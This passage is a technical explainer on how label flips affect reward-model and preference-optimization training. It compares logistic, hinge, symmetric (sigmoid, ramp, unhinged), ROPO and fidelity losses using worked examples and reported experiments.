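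Their construction needs only four examples. In terms of preferences, suppose each response has two features, accuracy and length, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

- In one pair, the better response leads by 1 on accuracy and the lengths are equal.
- In two pairs, the better response leads by 0.02 on accuracy but is 0.02 shorter.
- In one pair, the better response leads by 0.02 on accuracy and is 0.1 longer.

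A score based only on accuracy orders all four pairs correctly. But with 10% of labels flipped uniformly and unlimited data, the logistic fit weights accuracy at 2.45 and length at 9.27. The two pairs in which the better response is shorter then have margins of −0.14, so the reward model orders two of the four pairs incorrectly.

An accuracy weight of 100 would give the three close pairs comfortable margins, but every flipped label on the obvious pair would then add about 100 to the loss. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the accuracy weight low, so length determines how the close pairs are ranked. The one pair with a length difference of 0.1 affects the length weight more than the two pairs with a difference of 0.02.

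Long and Servedio prove that an example of this kind exists for every flip rate between 0 and 1/2 and for every smooth, convex, never-increasing loss that slopes downward at zero and tends to zero as the margin grows. The logistic and probit losses both meet these conditions. Neither capping the total weight nor stopping the boosting after a fixed number of rounds helps.

The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which has a corner at z = 1. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) confirms this in a list of common losses. The hinge loss can still fail. On the four pairs above, the hinge fit gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 9.8, and it gets the same two pairs wrong.

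*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports the same mechanism in a larger experiment. It applied LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, to a version of the problem with 21 features in which a simple majority vote is the best rule. After 100 rounds, the mislabeled obvious examples still had slopes close to 1, while each example the algorithm had sacrificed had only a small slope.

The theorem describes a worst case that requires a lopsided dataset. In the four-pair example, the logistic fit orders every pair correctly once the small differences of 0.02 grow beyond about 0.057, with the length difference of 0.1 growing in proportion. The theorem shows that convexity and a low flip rate don't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that the logistic loss fails on a typical dataset.

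### Is the loss to blame?

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) raised the question of whether such failures come from the loss, the algorithm or the combination. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, traced the failure on Long and Servedio's data to the linear model. They showed that linear classifiers trained with convex losses fail on this data, including with asymmetric losses that the original theorem did not cover. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers trained with the same losses make the best possible predictions on it at any flip rate below one half.

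Their explanation for trees uses the formula (1 − 2ε)p + ε. A tree makes a separate prediction for each group of examples, so it can match the recorded share in one group without affecting the others. In their experiments with four losses, the flips never affected trees or nearest neighbors, but linear classifiers fell to chance accuracy once the small differences shrank enough. The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), concludes more bluntly that neither the loss nor the algorithm is to blame.

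Long and Servedio had described the same way to avoid the problem. Their linear classifier must make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, whereas an unrestricted model can assign the same uncertainty to every example.

This result is partly reassuring for reward models, because a large neural network is much closer to a tree than to a two-feature linear model. However, Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their result doesn't address how a model judges new ones. A reward model also has to give each response a single score. In the example with A, B, C and E, the order came out wrong even though the scores could take any value, so a more flexible network can remove Long and Servedio's problem and still order responses wrongly.

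### Large networks can memorize wrong labels

The formula (1 − 2ε)p + ε applies when many labels on the same pair, or on pairs the network treats alike, contradict one another. But if a pair has only one label and that label is wrong, a large, flexible network can learn it. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown by 2017 that ordinary image classifiers can fit labels chosen at random.

If a network can fit every label, the logistic loss has no minimum. Long and Servedio point out that when a linear classifier fits all its examples, scaling up its weights increases every margin and always lowers the loss. The probability the model assigns to a wrong label then approaches 100% instead of settling at a value such as 90%.

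The slopes explain why memorization tends to come late. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and all margins are zero at the start of training, so the wrong labels supply 10% of the total push. Later, suppose the reward model orders every pair correctly with a gap of 4. The correct labels now have margins of 4 and barely push, while the wrong ones have margins of −4. The wrong labels then supply 86% of the total push under the logistic loss, 92% under probit, and all of it under hinge.

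Continued training therefore concentrates on labels that a careful judge would reverse and on hard pairs with correct labels. Because both have the same margins, a developer can't prevent memorization by discarding every label with a steep slope without also losing correct labels. The usual compromise is to stop training early, but developers may have to stop very early. The InstructGPT researchers found that a single pass over shuffled comparisons was enough to overfit a reward model, because many of the comparisons came from the same prompt and were closely related.

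### Guarantees for short training

Im and Li analyzed what a model has learned after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their bound is for preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly, and it covers the logistic loss, the hinge loss and a squared loss. In their setting, each prompt belongs to one of two groups that call for opposite answers. The network represents each prompt as a point on a d-dimensional sphere, where each group clusters around its own direction and γ measures how tight the clusters are.

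For N training examples with uniform flips, their theorem applies when the clusters are far enough apart and the flip rate satisfies

ε ≤ 1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)).

The error rate on new, correctly labeled examples is then, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the second formula. As long as there are enough examples, the guarantee is the same at 5% flips as at 30%. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so compared with clean labels, 10% flips require about 1.6 times as many, 25% require 4 times as many and 40% require 25 times as many.

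The guarantee is more useful for some clusters than others. In 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 0.00004 when γ = 1/2, but it is about 0.47 when γ = 1/8, so the guarantee then rules out almost nothing.

Im and Li tested these predictions by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behavior with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates for statements about willingness to make "acausal trades", where the two groups were far apart, than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where they were closer together. The pattern was similar for all three losses.

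In preference optimization, every margin is zero at the start, so the loss has the same slope on every pair, whichever loss is used. Uniform flips then multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2ε and leave its direction unchanged. The shape of the loss matters only once the margins have spread out. Even in Long and Servedio's example, the first step of gradient descent from zero weights favors accuracy over length by 1.06 to 0.06, which orders all four pairs correctly. The failure develops only later, as training approaches the minimum.

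The theorem is therefore compatible with the failures above, but it offers limited reassurance to someone training a reward model. Its two-answer setting is much simpler than ranking open-ended responses, where most pairs of responses are never compared. The guarantee also does not cover a model trained long enough to memorize its labels.

A second 2025 bound, from *SquareχPO*, does not depend on stopping early. It limits how far the trained policy's quality can fall below that of the policy it is compared with. For the case where every label has the same known chance of being flipped, earlier work had proved that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) for n comparisons, so halving it could take 16 times as much data. *SquareχPO* improves this to 1/√n, which requires only 4 times as much, by replacing the logistic loss with the squared error of the predicted probability. This error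 cannot exceed 1, however strongly the model disagrees with a label.

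## Choosing a symmetric loss that tolerates uniform flips

Under the logistic, probit and hinge losses, a flipped label on an obvious pair can add a very large amount to the total loss. A symmetric loss prevents this because its values at z and −z always add up to the same constant, K. Under this loss, uniform flips don't change which reward model has the lowest average loss, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate.

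### Why uniform flips cancel out

Let z be the margin a pair would have under its clean label. A flip turns z into −z, so the average loss on the recorded labels is

R_ε = average of (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

= average of (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z))

= (1 − 2ε)R + εK,

where R is the average loss on clean labels. If ε is below one half, the flips shrink the differences between reward models and add a constant, so both averages have the same minimizer. With K = 1 and 10% flips, for example, average losses of 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.26 and 0.34. The argument holds for any reward model, however limited, so it also covers linear models like the one in Long and Servedio's example.

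If the loss isn't symmetric, the constant εK becomes ε times the average of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). For the logistic loss, that sum is 1.39 at z = 0, 4.04 at z = 4 and about 100 at z = 100. Uniform flips therefore act like a penalty on wide margins, which is why the logistic fit kept the accuracy weight so low in Long and Servedio's example.

Even with a symmetric loss, flips make learning harder. They multiply differences in average loss by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, a reward model whose average loss is 0.01 above the minimum on recorded labels is therefore 0.05 above the minimum on clean ones. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states the guarantee for the limit of infinite data. With a finite dataset, the effects of the flipped labels don't cancel exactly.

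### Where the condition comes from

The idea comes from research on classifiers. Manwani and Sastry (2011) showed in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* that the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, tolerates label noise well. It is symmetric because any prediction is a mistake under exactly one of the two possible labels. But its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

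Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved that symmetric losses tolerate uniform flips and that the sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric. They also list a "probit loss", but it is a different function from −log Φ(z), which isn't symmetric.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a converse. If flips must never change which of two models has the lower average loss, even for models whose scores are partly random, then the loss has to be symmetric. Weaker forms of tolerance don't require symmetry. The squared error (1 − z)² isn't symmetric, for example, but for a linear model uniform flips only rescale its solution.

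Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, extended the result to scores that rank items. Suppose a learner has two piles of items, with a share π of good items in the first and a smaller share π′ in the second. It trains a score so that items from the first pile outrank items from the second. With a symmetric loss, the average loss over these pairs is

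(π − π′)R + K(1 − π + π′)/2,

where R is the average loss over pairs of one good and one bad item. The learner can therefore find the best ranking without knowing how contaminated either pile is. As in a reward model, the loss depends only on the difference between two scores. *RoLNiP* (2023) uses the same condition for another kind of pairwise label, which records whether two items belong to the same class.

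### The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

Three symmetric losses appear most often:

- Sigmoid: 1/(1 + eᶻ), with slope −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) and K = 1.
- Ramp: 1/2 − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1, with slope −1/2 for z between −1 and 1, slope 0 outside that range and K = 1.
- Unhinged: 1 − z, with slope −1 everywhere and K = 2.

The table compares them with the logistic loss, again giving slopes as absolute values.

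| Margin z | Logistic slope | Sigmoid loss | Sigmoid slope | Ramp loss | Ramp slope | Unhinged loss | Unhinged slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

The sigmoid loss is the probability that the reward model assigns to the opposite label. Its slope is the same at z and −z, as with any smooth symmetric loss. In the Canberra example, one correct label therefore cancels one misclick, whereas cancelling it under the logistic loss takes about 55 correct labels.

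Unlike the sigmoid and ramp losses, the unhinged loss is unbounded above and below. It tolerates flips because a correct label at z = 100 lowers the total by as much as a wrong one at z = −100 raises it. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that it is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaled or shifted versions. Symmetry means that ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z), and if ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line.

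The unhinged loss is a straight line with no minimum, so training with it requires a limit on the scores or a penalty on the weights. With a squared penalty on the weights of a linear model, the solution points in the direction of the average labeled feature difference. In Long and Servedio's example, this is the direction of the first gradient step from zero weights, and it orders all four pairs correctly.

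van Rooyen and colleagues tested a version of this problem with 800 training examples, averaging over 125 trials. At 40% flips, the hinge loss misclassified 42% of the test examples and the unhinged loss none. At 49% flips, the unhinged loss misclassified 34%, because such a small majority of correct labels is hard to detect in 800 examples. They also show that a strong enough squared penalty gives the hinge loss the same solution, and brings other smooth convex losses close to it. The penalty keeps every margin near zero, where those losses are almost straight.

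### From classifiers to reward models

Nishimori and colleagues applied these results to preference data in 2025. Their method, SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), trains a language model directly, as DPO does, but replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one.

Their theory begins with the random swap of positions described earlier, which evens out errors that favor one position. If a share π of the first responses are better, and annotators reverse labels at rate ε₁ when the first response is better and ε₂ when the second is, the error rate after swapping is πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂. This is an average over the whole dataset, so the rate on a particular pair may still depend on the order in which the annotator saw the two responses.

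Suppose careful judges prefer response X to response Y 40% of the time, but annotators reverse half of the preferences for whichever response comes second. If X always comes first, it receives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the labels, so a reward model trained with any sensible loss ranks it above Y. Swapping the responses after labeling can't correct this, because it leaves the loss unchanged. If annotators instead see the two orders equally often, X receives 70% of the labels when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, or 45% overall, and the model correctly ranks Y above X. Developers should therefore randomize the order before anyone labels the pair.

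The second step shows that the resulting reward is rank-preserving. It requires a classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose minimizer picks the more probable label for every input. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a symmetric loss is calibrated if it never increases and slopes downward at z = 0. The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses all meet these conditions, provided the scores are bounded where needed.

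The guarantee that the policy improves rests on several assumptions:

- On every pair with different true rewards, careful judges prefer the better response more than half the time.
- Every pair of possible responses has some chance of appearing in the data.
- Apart from the effect of position, the flip rate is the same on every pair and below one half.
- There is unlimited data, and training reaches the lowest possible average loss.
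- The starting policy gives every response some probability, and at least two responses differ in true reward.

The assumption about coverage matters even without flips. In the earlier example, judges compared A with C, B with E, and E with C, but never A with B. Suppose a developer trains the four scores on clean labels with the sigmoid loss, in small steps from equal scores. A leads B at first, but never by more than about 0.06. B overtakes A by the time A is about 1.9 above C, and its lead then keeps growing. This happens because B's lead over C is the sum of two growing gaps, B over E and E over C, while A's lead over C is a single gap.

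Uniform flips slow this process but don't otherwise change it, so the symmetric loss reaches the same wrong ranking as on clean labels. The logistic loss ranks A first on clean labels and B first when 10% of labels are flipped. Tolerance to flips is therefore useful only if the loss gives a good ranking on clean labels.

When the assumptions do hold, the logistic loss often preserves the order too. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that if a classifier can give any input any score, every calibrated loss leads to the correct decisions despite uniform flips. A reward model is more restricted, but the logistic loss still ranks the responses correctly under the Bradley-Terry model with equal coverage of all pairs. Any practical advantage of a symmetric loss must come from limited models, uneven coverage or finite data.

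### A test on handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The true reward was the digit itself, and the labels came from Bradley-Terry probabilities. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes, with 0% to 40% of the labels flipped. They measured how often the network scored the larger digit higher on 1,000 new pairs, averaging over five runs.

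The second column of the table below gives the share of training labels that favor the larger digit. This share is calculated from the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming all ten digits are equally common, rather than measured in the experiment.

| Flip rate | Labels favoring the larger digit | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
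| 10% | 83 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 75 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 67 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58 | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the ramp loss beat the logistic loss by 12.5 percentage points, and the sigmoid loss beat it by 10.5. Accuracy with the logistic and hinge losses stayed within about 2 points of the share of labels favoring the larger digit, which is about how well a network would do by copying the label of the most similar training pair. This suggests that these two losses led the network to memorize individual labels instead of averaging over the many pairs showing the same digits.

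The unhinged loss did poorly on clean labels, probably because the network's scores were limited to between −20 and 20. This loss pushes a digit's score as high as it can go if the digit wins more often than it loses, and as low as it can go if it loses more often. Digits 5 to 9 therefore all end up near 20, and digits 0 to 4 near −20. The reward model can then order the 25 pairs with one digit from each group, but does no better than chance on the other 20. This would give an accuracy of 77.8%, almost exactly the observed 77.7%. A squared penalty on the scores would avoid the problem here by making each score proportional to the digit's wins minus its losses.

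### A test on language models

The second experiment used Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct and 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's HH dataset or UltraFeedback. Nishimori and colleagues trained the model on the preferred responses for one pass, then on the pairs for another, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's response to each of 1,024 other prompts was more helpful than a reference response.

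They compared the sigmoid and ramp losses with ordinary DPO and with cDPO and rDPO, which adjust the logistic loss for a flip rate that the developer supplies. They also included the loss from *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over ten sets of generated responses.

| Dataset and flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO's loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
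|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
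| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Even with no labels flipped, it led by 1.3 and 3.0 points, more than half of those margins. Errors in the original datasets or a difference in how fast the models learned could explain this. The ramp loss was no better than DPO on HH at 40% flips.

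These differences are much smaller than the ones on digits. The language models saw each preference pair only once, so they had less opportunity to memorize wrong labels. Their margins also started at zero, where the logistic and sigmoid losses are both nearly straight. The experiment trained language models directly, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be for a separate reward model.

The statistical tests are also inconclusive. The ten seeds changed only the generated responses, so the tests don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The difference between the sigmoid loss and ROPO's loss at 40% flips was significant on UltraFeedback but not on HH.

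The result for rDPO is puzzling because rDPO was given the true flip rate and still did no better than DPO. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH with 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO won 84.4% of its comparisons and DPO won 69.8%. They tuned each method and used a different judge and opponent, which may partly explain the difference. The SymPO experiment may also contain a mistake. The paper's appendix prints the second term of rDPO's loss with the opposite sign to the correction in the paper's proof, which would turn rDPO into a rescaled form of label smoothing, the method behind cDPO. If the code has the same sign, the tie with DPO is not evidence against rDPO.

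These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "Robust" from the title. Its abstract describes SymPO's performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods, which fits the mixed results against ROPO's loss.

### What a symmetric loss gives up

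The sigmoid loss reduces the effect of misclicks by shrinking the gradient from every label that strongly contradicts the reward model's scores, including correct labels. In the second Canberra example, where the model had learned to prefer long answers, the useful correction falls from 0.98 under the logistic loss to 0.02. With the same small step size, moving a pair from z = −4 to z = 0 takes about 13 times as many steps as under the logistic loss, and moving it from z = −8 takes over 300 times as many. Under the ramp loss, a correct label at either margin has no effect, so the pair can recover only through what the model learns from other pairs.

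The sigmoid and ramp losses are also not convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting point. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that this is true of every useful symmetric loss that is never negative. For example, a reward model might have a single weight, w, on length, and train on four pairs. The better response is 1 unit longer in three of them and 10 units shorter in the fourth. The sigmoid loss is lowest when w is large and positive, which orders the first three pairs correctly. But gradient descent with small steps from w = 0 settles near w = −0.24, which orders only the fourth pair correctly.

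Training that starts from w = 0 stops at w = −0.24 with three pairs in the wrong order, because the fourth pair has the largest effect at first and pushes w below zero. If w starts above 0.24, it keeps growing and the same three pairs end up in the right order. Uniform flips change the speed of training but not the outcome. The logistic loss also gets the three pairs wrong, but it reaches w = −0.16 from any starting point, whereas a developer using the sigmoid loss may need to compare several starting points.

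Finally, a symmetric loss favors extreme scores. If a share q of the labels prefers the first response and the gap between the scores is g, the average sigmoid loss is

(1 − q) + (2q − 1)σ(−g).

Whenever the share of labels that agree, q, is above one half, the expected loss keeps falling as the score gap g grows. The ideal gap is therefore infinite whether 51% or 99% of the labels agree, so preference probabilities can't be recovered from the scores. Under the ramp loss, any gap of at least 1 is equally good.

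This doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning, two reward models with identical rankings could need different values of the penalty β just because one trained for longer. Capping the scores limits this but can also produce ties, as with the digits. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose a compromise, the barrier hinge loss, which is convex and never negative but symmetric only within a chosen range of margins.

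### ROPO's mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses

ROPO's loss retains some of the logistic loss's push on strongly contradicted labels. In terms of the margin, it is

(4α/(1 + α)²) · [−log σ(z) + α · σ(−z)].

α controls the weight of the sigmoid part, and the factor in front scales the steepest slope to 1. With α = 14, which Liang and colleagues use in their main experiments, the slope peaks just below z = 0, falls to 0.31 at z = −4 and levels off at 0.25 for very negative margins. A correct label at z = 4 has a slope of 0.07, so it takes about 4.6 of them to cancel one wrong label at z = −4, compared with 55 under the logistic loss and one under the sigmoid loss.

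The logistic part also keeps the scores finite, and a larger majority still produces a larger gap between them. For a single pair considered alone, the best gap is about 2.0 when 60% of the labels favor the first response and about 4.8 when 90% do, compared with 0.41 and 2.20 under the logistic loss. Liang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping some of the logistic loss: less extreme probabilities might prevent a language model from discriminating against minorities, and strong corrections can be useful when the labels are clean.

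However, the mixture is neither symmetric nor bounded. As z falls, the logistic part keeps growing, so the proof that flips leave the minimizer unchanged no longer applies. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize ROPO for not achieving full noise tolerance, but their experiments include neither ROPO nor a purely symmetric loss.

ROPO also uses its loss to find wrong labels. During training, it removes the pairs with the highest losses, then generates new responses to their prompts. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with ROPO and with DPO, and examined the fifth of pairs with the highest loss under each method. Flipped labels made up 60% of these pairs with ROPO and about 34% with DPO. Given the same reward model, the logistic loss, the sigmoid loss and their mixture would all flag the same pairs, because each loss rises as the margin falls. The improvement must therefore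 come from what the model learned, presumably because it had memorized fewer of the flipped labels.

Memorization would also explain why further training lowered the win rate with DPO but raised it with ROPO. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, with 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate with DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. With the full ROPO method, it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%, although the filtering and the new responses may account for part of the gain.

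To separate these effects, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, adding the parts of ROPO one at a time. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| With filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
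| With filtering and new responses | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

The loss alone scored 3.7 points higher than DPO with 40% of labels flipped and 1.4 points lower with none flipped. The comparison with no flips is less reliable because its DPO score is the published result for another team's model, Zephyr-7B-β. In this table, the loss contributed more than filtering at both 20% and 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method.

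The results changed little across α values of 6, 14 and 30. Smaller values worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summarization, where, according to the paper, judgments are more objective and results are more sensitive to noise.

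## Fidelity loss and what search ranking learned about outlier pairs

Microsoft used the logistic pairwise loss in 2005 to train RankNet, a neural network for ranking web pages, more than a decade before researchers used it to train reward models. A second group at Microsoft soon argued that a few badly misranked pairs could dominate this kind of training, and proposed the fidelity loss, which never exceeds 1 for any pair. A wrong label on an obvious pair pushes the scores much less under the fidelity loss than under the logistic loss, though more than under the sigmoid loss.

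### RankNet and the complaints about its loss

RankNet gives each document a score for a query and learns from pairs in which one document is more relevant than the other. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, convert the difference between two scores into a probability P = σ(r₁ − r₂), as in the Bradley-Terry model. They then compare P with a target P*, the probability that the first document should rank higher. Their loss is the cross-entropy

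−P* log P − (1 − P*) log(1 − P).

With a hard label, meaning a target of exactly 0 or 1, this is the logistic loss −log σ(z).

Burges and colleagues noted that the loss grows only linearly when the model strongly contradicts a label, and expected this to make it more robust to wrong labels than a quadratic loss. Their data, which covered 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine with up to 1,000 documents each, contained some wrong labels. Some documents rated "poor" were quite relevant, because the search engine had collected the ratings to compare top results. People had rated only a small share of the documents, and the researchers also used random unrated ones as examples of low relevance.

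RankNet still did well on NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that depends mostly on the top of the list. Its two-layer network scored 0.488 on test queries, compared with 0.460 for RankProp, the best of the older methods.

Microsoft's patent on the fidelity loss, *Learning a document ranking function using fidelity-based error measurements*, describes two problems with cross-entropy: it has no upper limit, so pairs that are hard to rank can bias the model, and its minimum is above zero unless the target P* is 0 or 1. At P* = 0.9, for example, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.325.

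The complaint about the minimum is weak. The 0.325 doesn't depend on the model, so subtracting it would leave every gradient unchanged. Burges and colleagues had also tested the case where the minimum is highest, by adding tied pairs with a target of 0.5 to artificial data. The network ordered about 69% of test pairs correctly at the largest training size, with or without the ties.

In *RankNet*, a retrospective on the Microsoft project, Chris Burges later described a different weakness in the system. Its training focused heavily on raising relevant documents from very low positions, at the expense of the few results that users see. The next system, LambdaRank, multiplied each pair's gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two documents would cause, which significantly improved the results.

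But LambdaRank's weights don't protect against wrong labels. If someone mistakenly rates a useless page "excellent" and the model correctly places it 500th, swapping it with the top result would change NDCG a lot, so the wrong label gets a large weight. Similar weights would cause the same problem in a reward model meant to be most accurate on the best responses, as best-of-N selection requires.

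### Where the fidelity loss comes from

In quantum physics, fidelity measures how similar two states are. For two probability distributions, it is the sum of √(pₓqₓ) over all outcomes x. This equals the cosine of the angle between two unit vectors whose coordinates are the square roots of each distribution's probabilities. Fidelity ranges from 0, for distributions with no outcome in common, to 1, for identical distributions.

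A comparison has only two outcomes, so the fidelity loss is

1 − [√(P*P) + √((1 − P*)(1 − P))].

The fidelity loss is the squared Hellinger distance between P and P*. It is 0 when P = P*, whatever the target, and never exceeds 1. When P is close to P*, it is about a quarter of the amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its own minimum. So apart from this constant factor, the two losses penalize small errors alike and differ only on large ones.

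The upper limit also helped with a problem specific to search, where a query with many rated documents produces far more pairs than a query with few and can dominate the total loss. The patent divides each pair's loss by the number of pairs for its query, which limits every query's contribution to 1. Cross-entropy loss can be divided the same way, but one badly misranked pair can still make a query's contribution very large.

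### What the FRank experiments tested

In the technical report *FRank* (2006), Tsai, Liu and colleagues combined the fidelity loss with a new ranking algorithm. On a large dataset from a commercial search engine, FRank's rankings were significantly better than those of RankNet, RankSVM (which uses the hinge loss) and RankBoost (which uses the exponential loss e⁻ᶻ). The conference version (2007) also reports better results than other methods on TREC, a set of public benchmarks for search.

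The experiments measured ranking quality on existing labels and did not add wrong ones, so neither result shows how the fidelity loss handles label errors. The results also don't isolate the effect of the loss, because FRank replaced RankNet's neural network with a weighted sum of simple rules, such as whether a query term appears in a page's title, and gave queries equal weight. Liu (2009), who had helped to develop FRank, reports in a survey of ranking methods that equal query weights significantly improved RankSVM without changing the shape of its loss. Equal weighting may also explain some of FRank's advantage over RankNet.

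Liu also points out a disadvantage of the fidelity loss, which is that it isn't convex and so is harder to minimize in theory.

### The effect of one wrong label

Most preference datasets contain one hard label per pair. The fidelity loss is then

1 − √σ(z), with slope −½√σ(z)·σ(−z).

This slope is the logistic slope multiplied by half the square root of σ(z), the probability that the model assigns to the label. The lower this probability, the more the factor reduces the label's effect. The table gives slopes as absolute values.

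| Margin z | Fidelity loss | Fidelity slope | Logistic slope | Sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.982 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | 0.866 | 0.066 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.655 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.293 | 0.177 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The slope is steepest at z = −0.69, where the model gives the label a probability of one third. FRank's algorithm also gives the most badly misranked pairs less weight than moderately misranked ones, because for a hard label the weight derived from the loss is proportional to √σ(z)·σ(−z). The patent, though, describes each round of training as concentrating on pairs that had a high loss in the previous round.

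In the Canberra example, the fidelity loss has a slope of 0.066 at the mistaken label (z = −4), compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss. Part of this difference is scale, which a larger step size would offset, since the fidelity slope is also lower at z = 0. Step size doesn't change the number of correct labels at z = 4 needed to cancel the wrong one, which is about 7.4 under the fidelity loss, 55 under the logistic loss and one under the sigmoid loss.

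When the reward model is wrong and the label is correct, the model also recovers faster under this loss than under the sigmoid loss. With the same small step size, training on correct labels takes about 6 times as many steps as under the logistic loss to move a pair from z = −4 to z = 0, and about 25 times as many from z = −8. The sigmoid loss takes 13 times and over 300 times as many steps as the logistic loss, respectively.

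### Between the logistic and sigmoid losses

Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu arrived at almost the same formula in 2018 while looking for a way to train image classifiers on wrong labels. Their generalized cross-entropy is

(1 − σ(z)^q)/q

in the pairwise case, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes the logistic loss, and at q = 1 it is the sigmoid loss. At q = ½ it is 2(1 − √σ(z)), exactly twice the fidelity loss for a hard label. The number of correct labels at margin m that cancel one wrong label at −m is e^((1−q)m), so a developer can use q to choose any compromise between the logistic and sigmoid losses.

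The fidelity loss is nearly symmetric, but not exactly. Its values at z and −z add up to 0.586 at z = 0, 0.716 at z = 2 and 0.875 at z = 4, and the sum approaches 1 for wide margins. The proof that uniform flips leave the best model unchanged needs a constant sum, so it doesn't apply. Zhang and Sabuncu proved a weaker guarantee for losses of this kind. Uniform flips multiply differences in clean loss by 1 − 2ε and, as explained earlier, add ε times the average of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). Between any two reward models, that average differs by at most 1 − 0.586 = 0.414. The model that minimizes the loss on flipped labels therefore has a clean loss at most

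0.414ε/(1 − 2ε)

above the lowest possible.

At a flip rate of 10%, this limit is 0.052. A misordered pair has a fidelity loss of at least 0.293, so if some model could bring the clean loss close to zero, the flips could cause the trained model to misorder at most 18% of pairs. This maximum is 8% at a flip rate of 5%, and 33% at 16%. Above a flip rate of 29%, the bound doesn't rule out a model that gives every response the same score.

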